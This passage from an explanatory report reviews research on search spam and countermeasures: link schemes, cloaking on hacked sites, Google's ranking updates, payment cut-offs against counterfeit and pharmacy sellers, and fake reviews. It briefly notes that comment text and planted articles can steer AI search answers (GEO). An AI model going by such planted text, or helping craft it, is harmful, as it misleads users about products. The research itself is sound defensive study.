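One of the researchers classified the sample himself after watching professional spam hunters at work, so the labels may be biased. More importantly, the people who made the spam in the 2003 index had no reason yet to work around TrustRank. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways a spammer can undermine that assumption. One is to post links on a reputable site's unmoderated message board. The other is to set up a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links from good pages, and that contains hidden links to spam.

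A spammer can also buy or hack a site that already has trusted links. The links stay in place when the owner changes, so the site keeps its score until someone checks it again. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by choosing seeds with established institutions behind them, but trust passes from the seeds to millions of sites nobody has checked.

### Comment spam and the nofollow tag

Blogs and wikis gave spammers an easy way to put links on other people's sites. *Nofollow tag* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, explains that spammers raised their own sites' rankings by placing links on many sites that anyone could edit.

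In January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* announced a label called "nofollow", which blog software could attach to every link in a comment. Google would give those links no credit in its rankings, and Yahoo and MSN planned to recognize the label too. Because all comment links lost their ranking benefit, nobody had to decide which comments were spam. In *rel="nofollow"* (2005), the programmer Simon Willison was optimistic about this attack on "the economics of comment spam", but he also reported a prediction by another blogger, Mark Pilgrim, that spammers would carry on in case they hit an undefended site.

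The arithmetic supports Pilgrim. If an automated comment costs a hundredth of a cent and a link that earns credit is worth one cent, comment spam stays profitable as long as more than 1% of the sites it reaches lack the label. Checking each site first might cost more than posting everywhere.

Fourteen years later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) noted that even Google's own blog had turned its comments off. The claim in the title is a trade journalist's judgement, and comment sections can get worse for other reasons. Nofollow's purpose was narrower. It kept the links that carried it from affecting rankings, whether or not it reduced spam on blogs.

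The label also doesn't affect the words around a link. If a comment praises a monitor, an AI search product that retrieves the page may still pass the comment to the model. Removing credit from links therefore gives little protection to a system that reads text.

### Cloaking and hacked sites

Search engines fetch pages with a program called a crawler. A website that recognizes the crawler can send it a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. Google's current spam rules give the example of a site that shows search engines a page about travel but visitors a page about discount drugs. Google mainly penalizes such sites by ranking them lower or removing them from its results. In 2006, it removed BMW's German site for using doorway pages, which are made to rank for a search and then send the visitor to another page.

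The threat of removal deters manipulators less when they use somebody else's site. In *deSEO* (2011), John, Yu and colleagues traced a campaign that put nearly 37 million pages on more than 5,000 hacked web servers running online shops over about ten weeks in 2010. The pages covered more than 20,000 popular search terms and linked heavily to one another, in effect forming a link farm on legitimate domains. People who clicked through reached a fake virus scan that urged them to install malicious software. The researchers counted over 81,000 visits. Even if the true number was several times higher, most of the pages never had a visitor, but this hardly mattered to the attackers because they didn't pay for the pages or the servers.

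A second campaign added cloaking. The hacked blogs served crawlers lists of links to the attackers' pages but showed readers the usual posts, so an owner looking at the blog would have noticed nothing.

Because a cloaked page can mislead whoever inspects it, John and colleagues started with page addresses. They took samples of more than 100 billion addresses that Bing's crawler had seen and looked for sites that had suddenly gained pages of a new kind named after trending searches. Their system, also called deSEO, grouped similar sites and discarded groups whose pages varied as much as ordinary pages do. In the January 2011 data, it reduced 272 groups to 16, and the researchers confirmed that 11 of those 16 were malicious.

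They then used the address patterns from these groups to check live results. They ran 120 searches by hand on Google and Bing and examined the top 100 results for each. About 36% of the searches returned at least one malicious link, nearly all of them on Google:

| Search terms | Google searches with a malicious link | Bing searches with a malicious link |
|---|---|---|
| 60 trending terms | 16 | 0 |
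| 60 terms that attackers had targeted | 27 | 1 |

The 36% may overstate how often people saw these links, since few look at the hundredth result and half of the terms were in the sample because attackers had already chosen them. For trending terms alone, Google's figure was 27%. But the count includes only links that matched the known patterns, so it misses campaigns that deSEO had not found. At the time, neither Google's nor Microsoft's browser warnings blocked any of the matching links.

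### Panda and Penguin

Content farms, a legal form of mass production, published large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) named eHow as an example. That February, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced the ranking change that became known as Panda, which lowered the rankings of sites that copied material or added little of value. It started in the United States, where it noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches.

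Google had a partial check on whether Panda demoted the right sites. A week before Panda launched, Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use this data, yet it affected 84% of the few dozen sites that people blocked most. This is decent evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, at least the most notorious ones, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of lesser-known sites whose rankings also changed. In April, Google (2011) began using the blocking data in cases where it had high confidence, so the data was no longer an independent check. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that Panda affected 6–9% of searches in most other languages.

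Panda made it riskier to fill a site with thin articles. Google described the change as lowering the rankings of *sites*, so publishers had to worry that their weak pages would drag down their better ones. Anyone with thin articles now had more reason to place them on a domain that Google already rated highly.

Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. One of Google's example pages contained text that rewriting had turned into nonsense, with links unrelated to the subject. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) estimated that users might notice a difference in 3.1% of English searches and in 5% of Polish ones, because Polish results contained more spam.

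These percentages measure how many results pages changed, not how much of the demoted material was spam or how much spam kept its ranking. Outsiders could not easily check either amount, because Google withheld the signals it used to stop people from gaming them.

Judging by Google's current rules, sellers of links seem to have turned to paid articles and guest posts with links meant to raise a ranking, and to free products given in exchange for a write-up with a link. The rules forbid all of these, but they allow paid links as advertising if the site labels them "nofollow" or "sponsored". A paid article needs the agreement of another site's owner, so it costs more than a page on a link farm. By the profit formula, this higher cost should deter more spam than removing cheap links faster would, but we can't confirm this from Google's figures.

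### Rented reputation and mass-produced text

Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. This is sensible, because a hospital's next page about blood pressure will probably resemble its earlier ones. But it also lets the owner of a domain with a good record charge others to publish pages there.

In March 2024, Google banned two ways of exploiting this (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*). "Expired domain abuse" means buying a lapsed domain to exploit its past reputation, for example by filling a former medical site with casino pages. "Site reputation abuse" means placing a third party's pages on a trusted site, with little oversight from the host, so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. Search marketers call this "parasite SEO". Google gave site owners until 5 May to comply with the second ban.

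A third new rule, on "scaled content abuse", covers mass-produced pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a program wrote them. Google already had a rule against automatically generated text, but it was not always clear anymore which pages that rule covered. The Decoder reported that the Polish satellite internet company TS2 Space had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog articles since February 2023 and gained millions of visits within a few months. That is several hundred articles a day, more than any content farm could produce cheaply with human writers.

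Based on its own evaluations, Google expected the March 2024 changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal material in its results by 40%, according to 9to5Google.

The rule on rented space has been the hardest to apply, because publishers have ordinary reasons to carry other companies' material. Judging by its examples, Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business news site if the text came from a marketplace selling the oil and no section of the site linked to the article. It would probably leave alone a news site's cooking section by a named freelancer, even with links that earn a commission, as long as the interviews were original and the publisher took editorial responsibility. A company can therefore still use a publisher's reputation, but it has to pay for material that fits the site, and only some of that material will be as useful to readers as it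 looks.

In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* described a gentler method. Google's systems can treat part of a site as a separate site, so that part no longer benefits from the reputation of the whole. Google says this is not a penalty, because the section has to rank on its own merits.

The distinction later became important in Europe, where news publishers complained that Google was punishing a normal source of income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. Google called the investigation misguided in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers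 under its spam policy from Sunday*.

Penalties that Google's human reviewers impose under this rule stopped affecting results for people searching in the European Economic Area on 30 August 2026, according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). The penalties still apply elsewhere, and Google may still treat the section as separate from the rest of the site within the EEA.

Separation alone probably deters publishers less than a penalty does, although it also does less harm when Google misjudges an honest section. A penalty can push a rented section below where it would rank alone, so the publisher risks losing traffic the section would have earned by itself. Separation removes only the advantage the section gets from the rest of the site, and under Google's rules this does not happen immediately. A publisher in Europe can therefore rent out space, earn from it until Google's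 ranking systems separate the section, and end up no worse off than if the section had stood alone from the start.

### A year of product-review searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) offers the best look at what these measures had achieved by 2023. The researchers wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from three search engines, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of popular web pages by their words alone.

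The researchers counted pages with affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. They also manually classified the sites that appeared most often.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Share of frequent sites that were spam | Share of frequent sites that were review farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
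| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Review farms mass-produce shallow product lists but have some editorial material, while the spam sites had none. The last two columns are shares of the sites that appeared most often, so the 9% for Google is not the share of its results that were spam. Careful product testers also use affiliate links, so having one doesn't prove that a site is spam. But every page the researchers inspected that had more than 100 affiliate links belonged to a spam site.

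Affiliate links appeared on only 2.35% of pages in the larger web collection behind ChatNoir. Reviews are more likely than other pages to carry such links, which explains some of the gap. But higher-ranked results also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. This pattern holds for averages at each rank and can't predict a single page's rank.

ChatNoir's low figures are surprising because it ranks pages by their words, a method that keyword stuffing defeated in the 1990s. One explanation Bevendorff and colleagues consider is that people optimize pages for the big commercial engines, so their tricks do little on ChatNoir. ChatNoir returned fewer reviews and searched a smaller collection, which would also lower its figures. If the first explanation is right, even a simple ranking signal can look reliable as long as nobody earns money by faking it. AI search products that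 appeared to resist manipulation before GEO became a business may have done so for the same reason.

Google made eleven substantial ranking changes during the study. The number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results dropped sharply after September 2022 and fell again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Spam sites usually vanished quickly, while review farms lasted longer, and those that disappeared after an update often came back. The vocabulary of the results also became less varied on all three engines, which suggests that the text was getting worse even where there were fewer affiliate links.

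Some of the spam sites had probably belonged to someone else before a spammer bought or hijacked them. Others had begun as plausible review sites and then switched to mass-produced lists. In both cases the site had earned a real reputation before it turned to spam, which is a version of the weakness in TrustRank. Among sites that entered Google's 30 most frequent for the first time, magazines seemed to be the most common type. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that attaching a low-quality review section to a respectable publication pays well. The study ended before the rule on rented space took effect, so it cannot show whether that rule changed the business.

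The results also cover only one kind of search. People who type "best headphones" are about to spend money, so their searches attract far more manipulation than a question about history would. This focus is useful here because GEO firms care about the same kind of question.

### What rank tracking misses

Bevendorff and colleagues' method is large-scale rank tracking, in which someone repeats the same searches and records which pages appear where. It can show that a site lost its place within two weeks of an update or regained it a month later. With enough searches, it can also compare search engines.

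It is hard to explain a change in search results from the rankings alone. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy results fell by almost 70%, and at least two causes could have produced the same rankings. Bing may have cracked down on spam, or Google's updates may have made some spam sites unprofitable, so their owners shut them down and they disappeared from Bing too.

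A record of rankings also can't show how much spam a countermeasure deterred, because a search has a fixed number of places. Imagine that 100 spam sites compete for 20 places and five get in. A new penalty then drives 80 of the 100 out of business, but the five that got in are among the survivors and keep their places. The record shows no change, though most of the spam has gone. The record can also show an improvement when buyers are no better off. If those five sites add enough editorial material to pass as magazines, they no longer count as spam, but buyers still see paid recommendations. Bevendorff and colleagues' two raters disagreed about whether seven sites were magazines or review farms, and those sites were given the benefit of the doubt.

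A search engine's internal records would show the pages it filtered out, but not the ones that people decided were no longer worth making. Estimating how many pages were never made requires either information from the sellers, such as prices and income, or a comparison with places where the countermeasure did not apply.

Google's change in Europe has created one such comparison. A researcher could now run the same searches from inside and outside the European Economic Area and see how far the penalties lower rented sections in the rankings. It would still be hard to measure how much the penalties deter publishers, because a publisher with readers in both places makes one decision for both. Automated collection of results for rank checking would also need Google's permission under its spam rules, which now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers too.

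## Field studies of what stopped search manipulation

Several research teams looked beyond the rankings by placing test orders with the sellers, infiltrating their servers or tracing their payments. Most of these teams studied sellers of illegal goods, who have little reputation to protect.

### Counterfeit luxury goods

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) tracked sellers of counterfeit luxury goods in Google's results from November 2013 to July 2014. A copy of a $2,400 handbag sells for about $250 and can cost as little as $20 to make. To find buyers, a campaign uses hundreds or thousands of doorway pages, many on hacked sites, that lead to stores selling the fakes.

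Every day the researchers searched for 100 phrases for each of 16 brands or product types and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.8 million "poisoned" results, which led through 27,008 doorway sites to 7,484 stores. Using a classifier trained on hand-labeled pages, they traced 58% of these results to 52 campaigns. For the five worst-affected brands, campaigns at their peak held 31% to 42% of the top 100 results.

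The stores numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could estimate sales by creating test orders. They created 1,408 at 290 stores. If one test order gets the number 1,200 and another a week later gets 1,310, customers started at most 109 orders in between. Some customers left before paying, so the estimates are upper limits, but they show when business slowed.

| Intervention | Share it reached | Delay | What happened to orders |
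|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion by Google | Unknown | Unknown | Slowed in one large campaign |
| Google's "This site may be hacked" label | 2.5% of poisoned results | 13–32 days | No clear effect |
| Seizure of the store's domain by the brand owner | 3.9% of stores | 48–68 days | Fell at a seized store, held steady at the campaign's other stores |

The evidence for demotion comes mainly from a campaign the researchers called KEY, which had the most doorways. In December 2013, KEY lost most of its places in the top 100 search results, and Google labeled about half of those that remained as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and the stores then stopped processing payments. Outsiders don't know whether Google pushed the pages down or the operators had already stopped promoting them.

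Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Wang, Der and colleagues take this as a sign that Google would have to push such pages out of the top 100. They may be right, but the customers could also have come from searches the team didn't track. The team's searches found only 83 of the 174 doorways that sent traffic to one counterfeit Chanel store, which had left its visitor statistics public.

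Google usually put the labels only on a hacked site's home page, while the doorways were often inner pages. Labeling every page on the same sites would have raised the number of labeled results from 68,193 to 102,104, still less than 4% of the total. The larger problem was that Google had not labeled most of the hacked sites at all. People could also click through a labeled result without any further warning.

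Seizing a domain takes a court case and costs 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new one. Brand owners therefore seized domains in batches, often months apart, and took nearly 40,000 in about two years. Wang, Der and colleagues caution that their method misses some seizures, so the share of stores seized was probably higher than 3.9%.

Campaigns kept spare domains ready. Of the 290 seized stores the researchers saw, 187 reappeared at a new address. The average delay was 7 or 15 days, depending on which firm carried out the seizure. One campaign redirected its doorways within 24 hours. The Chanel store had already moved by the time the brand owner seized its first domain. A store that sold for 60 days before a seizure and took 7 days to reappear would lose about a tenth of its selling time.

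Brand owners also acted separately against sellers who dealt in many brands. One campaign promoted stores for 30 brands, so a seizure by any one brand owner did not affect most of the campaign's income.

### Poisoned pharmacy searches

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, tracked Google's results for drug-related searches from April 2010 to September 2013. Attackers had hacked ordinary websites so that people who arrived from a drug search landed at an unlicensed pharmacy. The share of results that redirected people this way rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results.

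Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered the share of redirecting results by only 2.3 percentage points in the following month, and the share rose by 15.5 points between April and June.

Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google gradually stopped telling websites what their visitors had searched for, which the hacked sites used to decide whom to redirect. The share of redirecting results still rose by 9.9 points, although this change should have hurt the attackers more than Google's previous one. Google had announced it well in advance so that honest sites could prepare, which gave the attackers the same notice.

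Redirecting results fell by roughly 20 points, but only in 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had switched to encrypted search by default, which hid search terms from websites for most desktop users. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that the browsers caused the decline. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects became rarer, so some of the manipulation had probably just changed form.

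Website owners, meanwhile, cleaned up hacked sites faster, and the median time before a site stopped redirecting visitors fell from about 30 days to about 15. To keep the same number of pages working, attackers needed to hack sites twice as fast. They exceeded that rate, since infected sites rose from about 1 to nearly 4 per 100 results by late 2012. The researchers improved their detection in April 2012, which may explain part of the increase, but the increase began in late 2011.

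Traffic brokers, the servers that collect visitors from many hacked sites and pass them on to pharmacies, faced less pressure. Their median survival was 86 days, compared with 34 for hacked sites on the same measure. Only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten brokers a day. When one American cloud company shut its brokers out in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. If all seven networks had acted at once, it might have worked much better, but nobody tried this during the study.

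The four-year study did not measure sales. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) had used the study's first nine months of data to estimate that between 0.3% and 3% of searches led to a sale. It also estimated that redirection sold more illegal drugs than email spam did. Fittler (2022), who studied searches for erectile dysfunction drugs in Europe, still describes redirection as one of the illegal trade's most common methods.

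### A botnet under little pressure

In *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker describe infiltrating a botnet, a network of hacked websites controlled by one operator. After about 40 attempts, they found a site owner who was willing and able to send them the operator's software. They used it to monitor the botnet from October 2011 to June 2012.

The botnet was small and changed little. It had 695 active sites on average and used only 1,497 in total over nine months, whereas an email spam botnet could replace thousands of machines in a day. More than half of the sites that dropped out had lasted over two months. The software could fall back on emergency addresses if the operator lost the main server, but the operator had not registered any of them, apparently because nobody had tried to shut down the main server. When the researchers warned nearly 70 site owners, seven removed the software.

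Most of this monitoring took place after the botnet's peak months, when defenders had less reason to act against it. But 537 of the sites also appeared in search data from the previous year, and attackers had controlled most of those since April 2011, including throughout the peak.

During ten days that April, this botnet supplied 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches. Within 24 hours of the first poisoned result for a search, the average number of poisoned results nearly tripled. Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting the poisoning, and most of the traffic for a trending topic may have passed by then.

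The botnet's activity collapsed along with the trade in fake antivirus software, its most profitable product. The operator had sent most visitors to this software until the FBI moved against the trade in June 2011. From July to October, hardly any of the botnet's results for trending searches redirected people. The operator tried pirated software, malicious downloads and pay-per-click advertising, but never at the earlier scale, and stopped redirecting visitors in December.

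The operator still had hundreds of hacked sites and could manipulate rankings, but no longer had anything as lucrative to sell. The evidence comes from only one botnet, and the later months are harder to compare because the operator switched to other search terms in September. But the drop began before that switch, so the loss of income is the most plausible explanation.

### Spam on cloud hosts

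Liao, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services*, studied ten hosting services, including Amazon S3 and Google Drive. Eight offered free space, where spammers put pages aimed at long, specific search phrases that few other pages compete for, such as "green coffee bean cleanse australia". The researchers found 318,470 such pages in 3,186 directories, the folders users create for their sites. They tracked the phrases for a year, and on average 6% of the pages ranked in the top 10 search results.

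The hosts removed pages but often left the directories open. Pages lasted about 7 weeks on average, and directories about 20. New pages appeared faster than the hosts deleted old ones, and 23% of the new ones were in directories the researchers had already identified as abusive.

Liao and colleagues estimated that one spammer with 384 pages earned $396 in October 2014 and $665 in January 2015. They used real click counts but took the income per click, 26.5 cents, from earlier research. The earnings were small, but the costs were also low. Liao and colleagues suggest that hosts make accounts more expensive to open, which is consistent with the profit formula, but they had no host on which to test this.

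Most of the spammers earned commissions from affiliate networks, which use an ID in each affiliate link to determine whom to pay. The researchers traced 225,008 of the pages to 342 IDs. A network could close one ID and cut off the income from an average of about 660 pages, wherever the spammer had put them, but most networks waited for a complaint before acting.

### Following the payments

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the same kind of bottleneck in email spam. They collected three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases, tracing each step from the web address in the message to the bank that took the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam advertising drugs, replica goods and software.

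The researchers proposed that card companies refuse payments to known spammers who used those banks, according to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Brand owners and card companies soon provided a test. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 programs that sold drugs and 15 that sold counterfeit software. Each program ran the stores and took payments, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 40% of each drug sale. To accept cards, a program needed a merchant account at a bank.

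An investigator would place a test order to find out which bank processed the payment. The brand owner would then complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank if it kept serving the seller. Over two years the researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and compared the results with the dates of about 170 complaints.

A program can replace a lost domain in minutes for a few dollars, but losing its bank is far worse. Banks that accept risky merchants often hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A program that loses its account can lose that money too, which may come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and may then need weeks to find another bank.

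In November 2011, a large software company began complaining about every account it could find. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, as saying this "all but shut down the entire OEM ecosystem", meaning the trade in pirated brand-name software. A couple of programs survived by dropping that company's products. One of the trade's few banks failed in the same month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints probably weren't the only cause of the decline.

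Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough and did less damage. Some programs closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer visitors completed their orders. Savage (2013) put the profit in this kind of business at 16.3% of revenue, after direct costs of 70.8% and indirect costs of 12.8%. If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs stay fixed, a program loses money only when sales drop by more than about 56%. A seller with these margins could easily stay profitable after losing a tenth of its selling time to domain seizures.

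The sellers adapted here as well. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that share blacklists of suspected investigators and try to block test purchases but not real customers. Such blocking makes complaints harder to bring. Some of the test orders refused in *Priceless* may also have come from programs whose payments still worked, which would exaggerate the damage. The researchers partly guarded against this by reading what the programs told their own spammers about payment problems.

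### Ranking the interventions

| Rank | Intervention | Best field evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting off the money | Counterfeit software programs lost their card payments, and the botnet went quiet | Somebody has to identify the account, and the payment company has to act |
| 2 | Lowering the value of the signal | KEY's orders slowed when its pages lost their rankings | Pharmacy spam recovered from Panda within about three months |
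| 3 | Raising the cost of identities | Programs struggled to replace bank accounts but easily replaced domains | No team tested it directly, and it also burdens honest newcomers |
| 4 | Penalizing the beneficiary | Orders fell at a store that lost its domain | The store could take another name |
| 5 | Removing pages | Hacked sites and cloud pages, in large numbers and over long periods | New pages cost almost nothing |

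The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly secure, while the middle is a matter of judgement. Making identities harder to obtain ranks third, despite the lack of a direct test, because it helps explain the other results. Sellers need weeks and a good record to get a merchant account, so losing one is a serious setback, whereas they can replace a domain, a hacked blog or a free cloud folder the same day.

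Lowering the value of a signal, as TrustRank and the nofollow tag did, ranks second because it can affect even manipulators nobody has identified. However, a search company has to keep doing it.

Page removal comes last because the removals the teams measured took weeks and missed most of the pages. The teams did not observe a host or search engine that removed nearly all the pages within hours, which might have produced a very different result.

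### How far this applies to legal businesses

The order would be different for a maker of blood pressure monitors than for a counterfeiter. Visa won't close the monitor maker's account for planting articles, because the rules behind these payment cut-offs concern illegal goods. Cutting off money is still useful only where an intermediary, such as an affiliate network, pays for each sale. The cloud study is the most relevant here because many of the spammers it studied worked for reputable networks, including Amazon's, whose policies already prohibited spam.

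Demotion would probably hurt a legal company less than an unlicensed pharmacy. Unlicensed pharmacies depend on manipulated results partly because they can't buy search advertising. Google paid $500 million to settle a US case over accepting their ads, and has since kept those ads out of its search results. A legal company that loses its unpaid rankings can still advertise, sell through retailers and rely on customers who know its name.

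That name makes penalties on the beneficiary much more effective. The counterfeit Chanel store could change its address because its customers had never heard of it. A real manufacturer can't abandon its brand every two months, and text planted to influence an AI answer has to name the product it promotes, so a penalty attached to the name would follow the company wherever its agency published next. For companies that operate legally, penalizing the beneficiary probably belongs at or near the top of the ranking, as long as the evidence shows who ordered the work and not just who benefited.

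The agencies may be easier to identify than their clients. In each of these trades, a small number of operators were responsible for an enormous number of pages, and the Chinese network of paid articles suggests that GEO can be just as concentrated. Action against one such agency would affect many clients at once, without anyone having to prove what each client knew. But an agency can reopen under a new name, so the penalty would have to take away something it can't quickly replace, such as its payment accounts or its access to established publishers.

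## Fake reviews, paid encyclopedia edits and reputation repair

Businesses have long paid for fake reviews, covertly edited encyclopedia articles and tried to bury or remove bad press. AI systems now draw on many of the same pages. Because the people involved hide what they do, most of the evidence comes from statistical comparisons, volunteer investigations and leaked files.

### Counting fakes that nobody can identify

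Because a good fake review looks like a genuine one, *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the same US hotels on two websites instead of trying to classify individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore required a card payment, which also let Expedia identify the reviewer.

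A simple comparison of the two sites would prove little, because TripAdvisor's users may just be harsher. Comparing hotels that have close neighbours with hotels that don't would also prove little, because one group may be worse. Mayzlin and colleagues combined the two comparisons:

$$\Delta=(T_n-E_n)-(T_0-E_0)$$

*T* and *E* are the shares of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. The subscript *n* marks hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre, and 0 marks isolated ones. Suppose the shares are 27% and 20% for hotels with neighbours, and 23% and 18% for isolated hotels. Then Δ is 7 − 5 = 2 percentage points. Harsher users on one site would raise its share for both groups, and worse hotels in one group would raise that group's share on both sites, so both effects cancel out. The remaining difference is a surplus of bad reviews on TripAdvisor, where faking is easy,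 for hotels with a nearby rival that would gain from it.

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 30 of them with one or two stars. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. They also estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. This makes sense because a large company caught faking reviews for one hotel risks the reputation of all its hotels.

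The evidence for attacks on rivals is stronger than the evidence for self-praise. The apparent self-praise might arise because TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The estimate of self-praise fell by about half when the researchers allowed for features such as a hotel's age and quality tier, and features they couldn't observe might shrink it further. It is much harder to see why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because the one next door has a small owner.

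Mayzlin and colleagues also give a simple model of how much a hotel will fake. If it charges a price *p*, its best amount of self-praise is

$$e^*=\frac{p}{2\delta t}$$

Here δ measures the damage a hotel suffers if caught, and *t* measures how strongly customers prefer one of two rival hotels for reasons other than quality. Doubling the damage halves the faking. Customers in the model know all this and discount the reviews by exactly the right amount, so the faking changes nobody's choice. But a hotel that stopped would lose business, because customers would go on discounting its reviews. Every hotel therefore has to keep paying for manipulation, as the skincare brands did in Chu and Hou's experiments.

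### Yelp's filter as a measuring instrument

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurants on Yelp, which moves reviews to a separate page if its software flags them as suspicious. They used these filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud. Zervas told The Harvard Crimson that the software classified about one in five submitted reviews as fake, but he warned that it could filter genuine reviews and miss fake ones.

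These errors don't necessarily ruin a comparison between restaurants. If a share *f* of a restaurant's reviews is fake, and Yelp filters a fraction *a* of the fakes and *b* of the genuine reviews, the filtered share is

$$s=b+(a-b)f$$

Suppose the filter removes 80% of fake reviews (*a* = 0.8) and 10% of genuine ones (*b* = 0.1). A restaurant with no fakes then has 10% of its reviews filtered, and one with 20% fakes has 24% filtered. Neither figure matches the true share of fakes, but the restaurant with more fakes still has the higher figure. The method fails if *b* differs between kinds of restaurant. For example, the software might filter more reviews from people who have written only one, and those people might prefer independent restaurants. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that a Yelp sting had caught buying reviews, and found a similar pattern.

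Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors. The last two results match the hotel study, even though the methods for inferring fraud were completely different. Small businesses have a large incentive to fake reviews. Luca had earlier found that one more star on Yelp raised revenue by 5% to 9%.

### Sellers who recruited on Facebook

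*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) identified Amazon sellers who were buying reviews through private Facebook groups. The sellers recruited reviewers there and refunded the price of the product after a five-star review appeared. For about 15% of the products, they also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. On a typical day the researchers found about 23 such groups, with some 16,000 members each. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

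Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting. The team then followed those products on Amazon.

| Measure | After recruiting began | After recruiting stopped |
|---|---|---|
| New reviews per week | Roughly doubled | Fell |
| Average rating of new reviews | Rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then faded within two to four weeks | Fell below its level before the campaign |
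| Units sold per week | Rose from about 16 to 20 | Fell |
| Position in Amazon's search results | Improved | Stayed better for at least two months |
| Share of one-star reviews | No lasting rise | Rose by about 70% |

The sales figures include purchases by the paid reviewers. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during the campaign, so this comparison can't show how much the fake reviews contributed.

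Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers got little for their money, so He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a comparison group for 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times. Sales of the 74 products kept declining, and their sales rank (a number that is lower for products that sell more) rose by about 22%. For the other products, the rank was about 31% lower than it would have been without the fakes. The working paper reports this as a 45.5% reduction, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale means 31%; 45.5% is how much higher the rank would have been without the fakes.

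For example, a product ranked 10,000th would have slipped to about 12,200th without fake reviews, and reached about 8,400th with them. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about a 14% to 45% reduction in rank number, and a change in rank doesn't translate directly into units sold. The comparison products were also older and had more reviews, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching similar products. When they repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the effect disappeared, as it should if the purge caused it.

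### Which products buy praise

Of the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews, only 94 were in their first month on sale when the sellers began recruiting reviewers. The products' average rating before the first Facebook post was 4.4 stars, slightly above that of competing products, though earlier campaigns that the researchers didn't see may have inflated it. Sales had typically been falling for several weeks before a campaign. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, although a famous brand might use more private channels.

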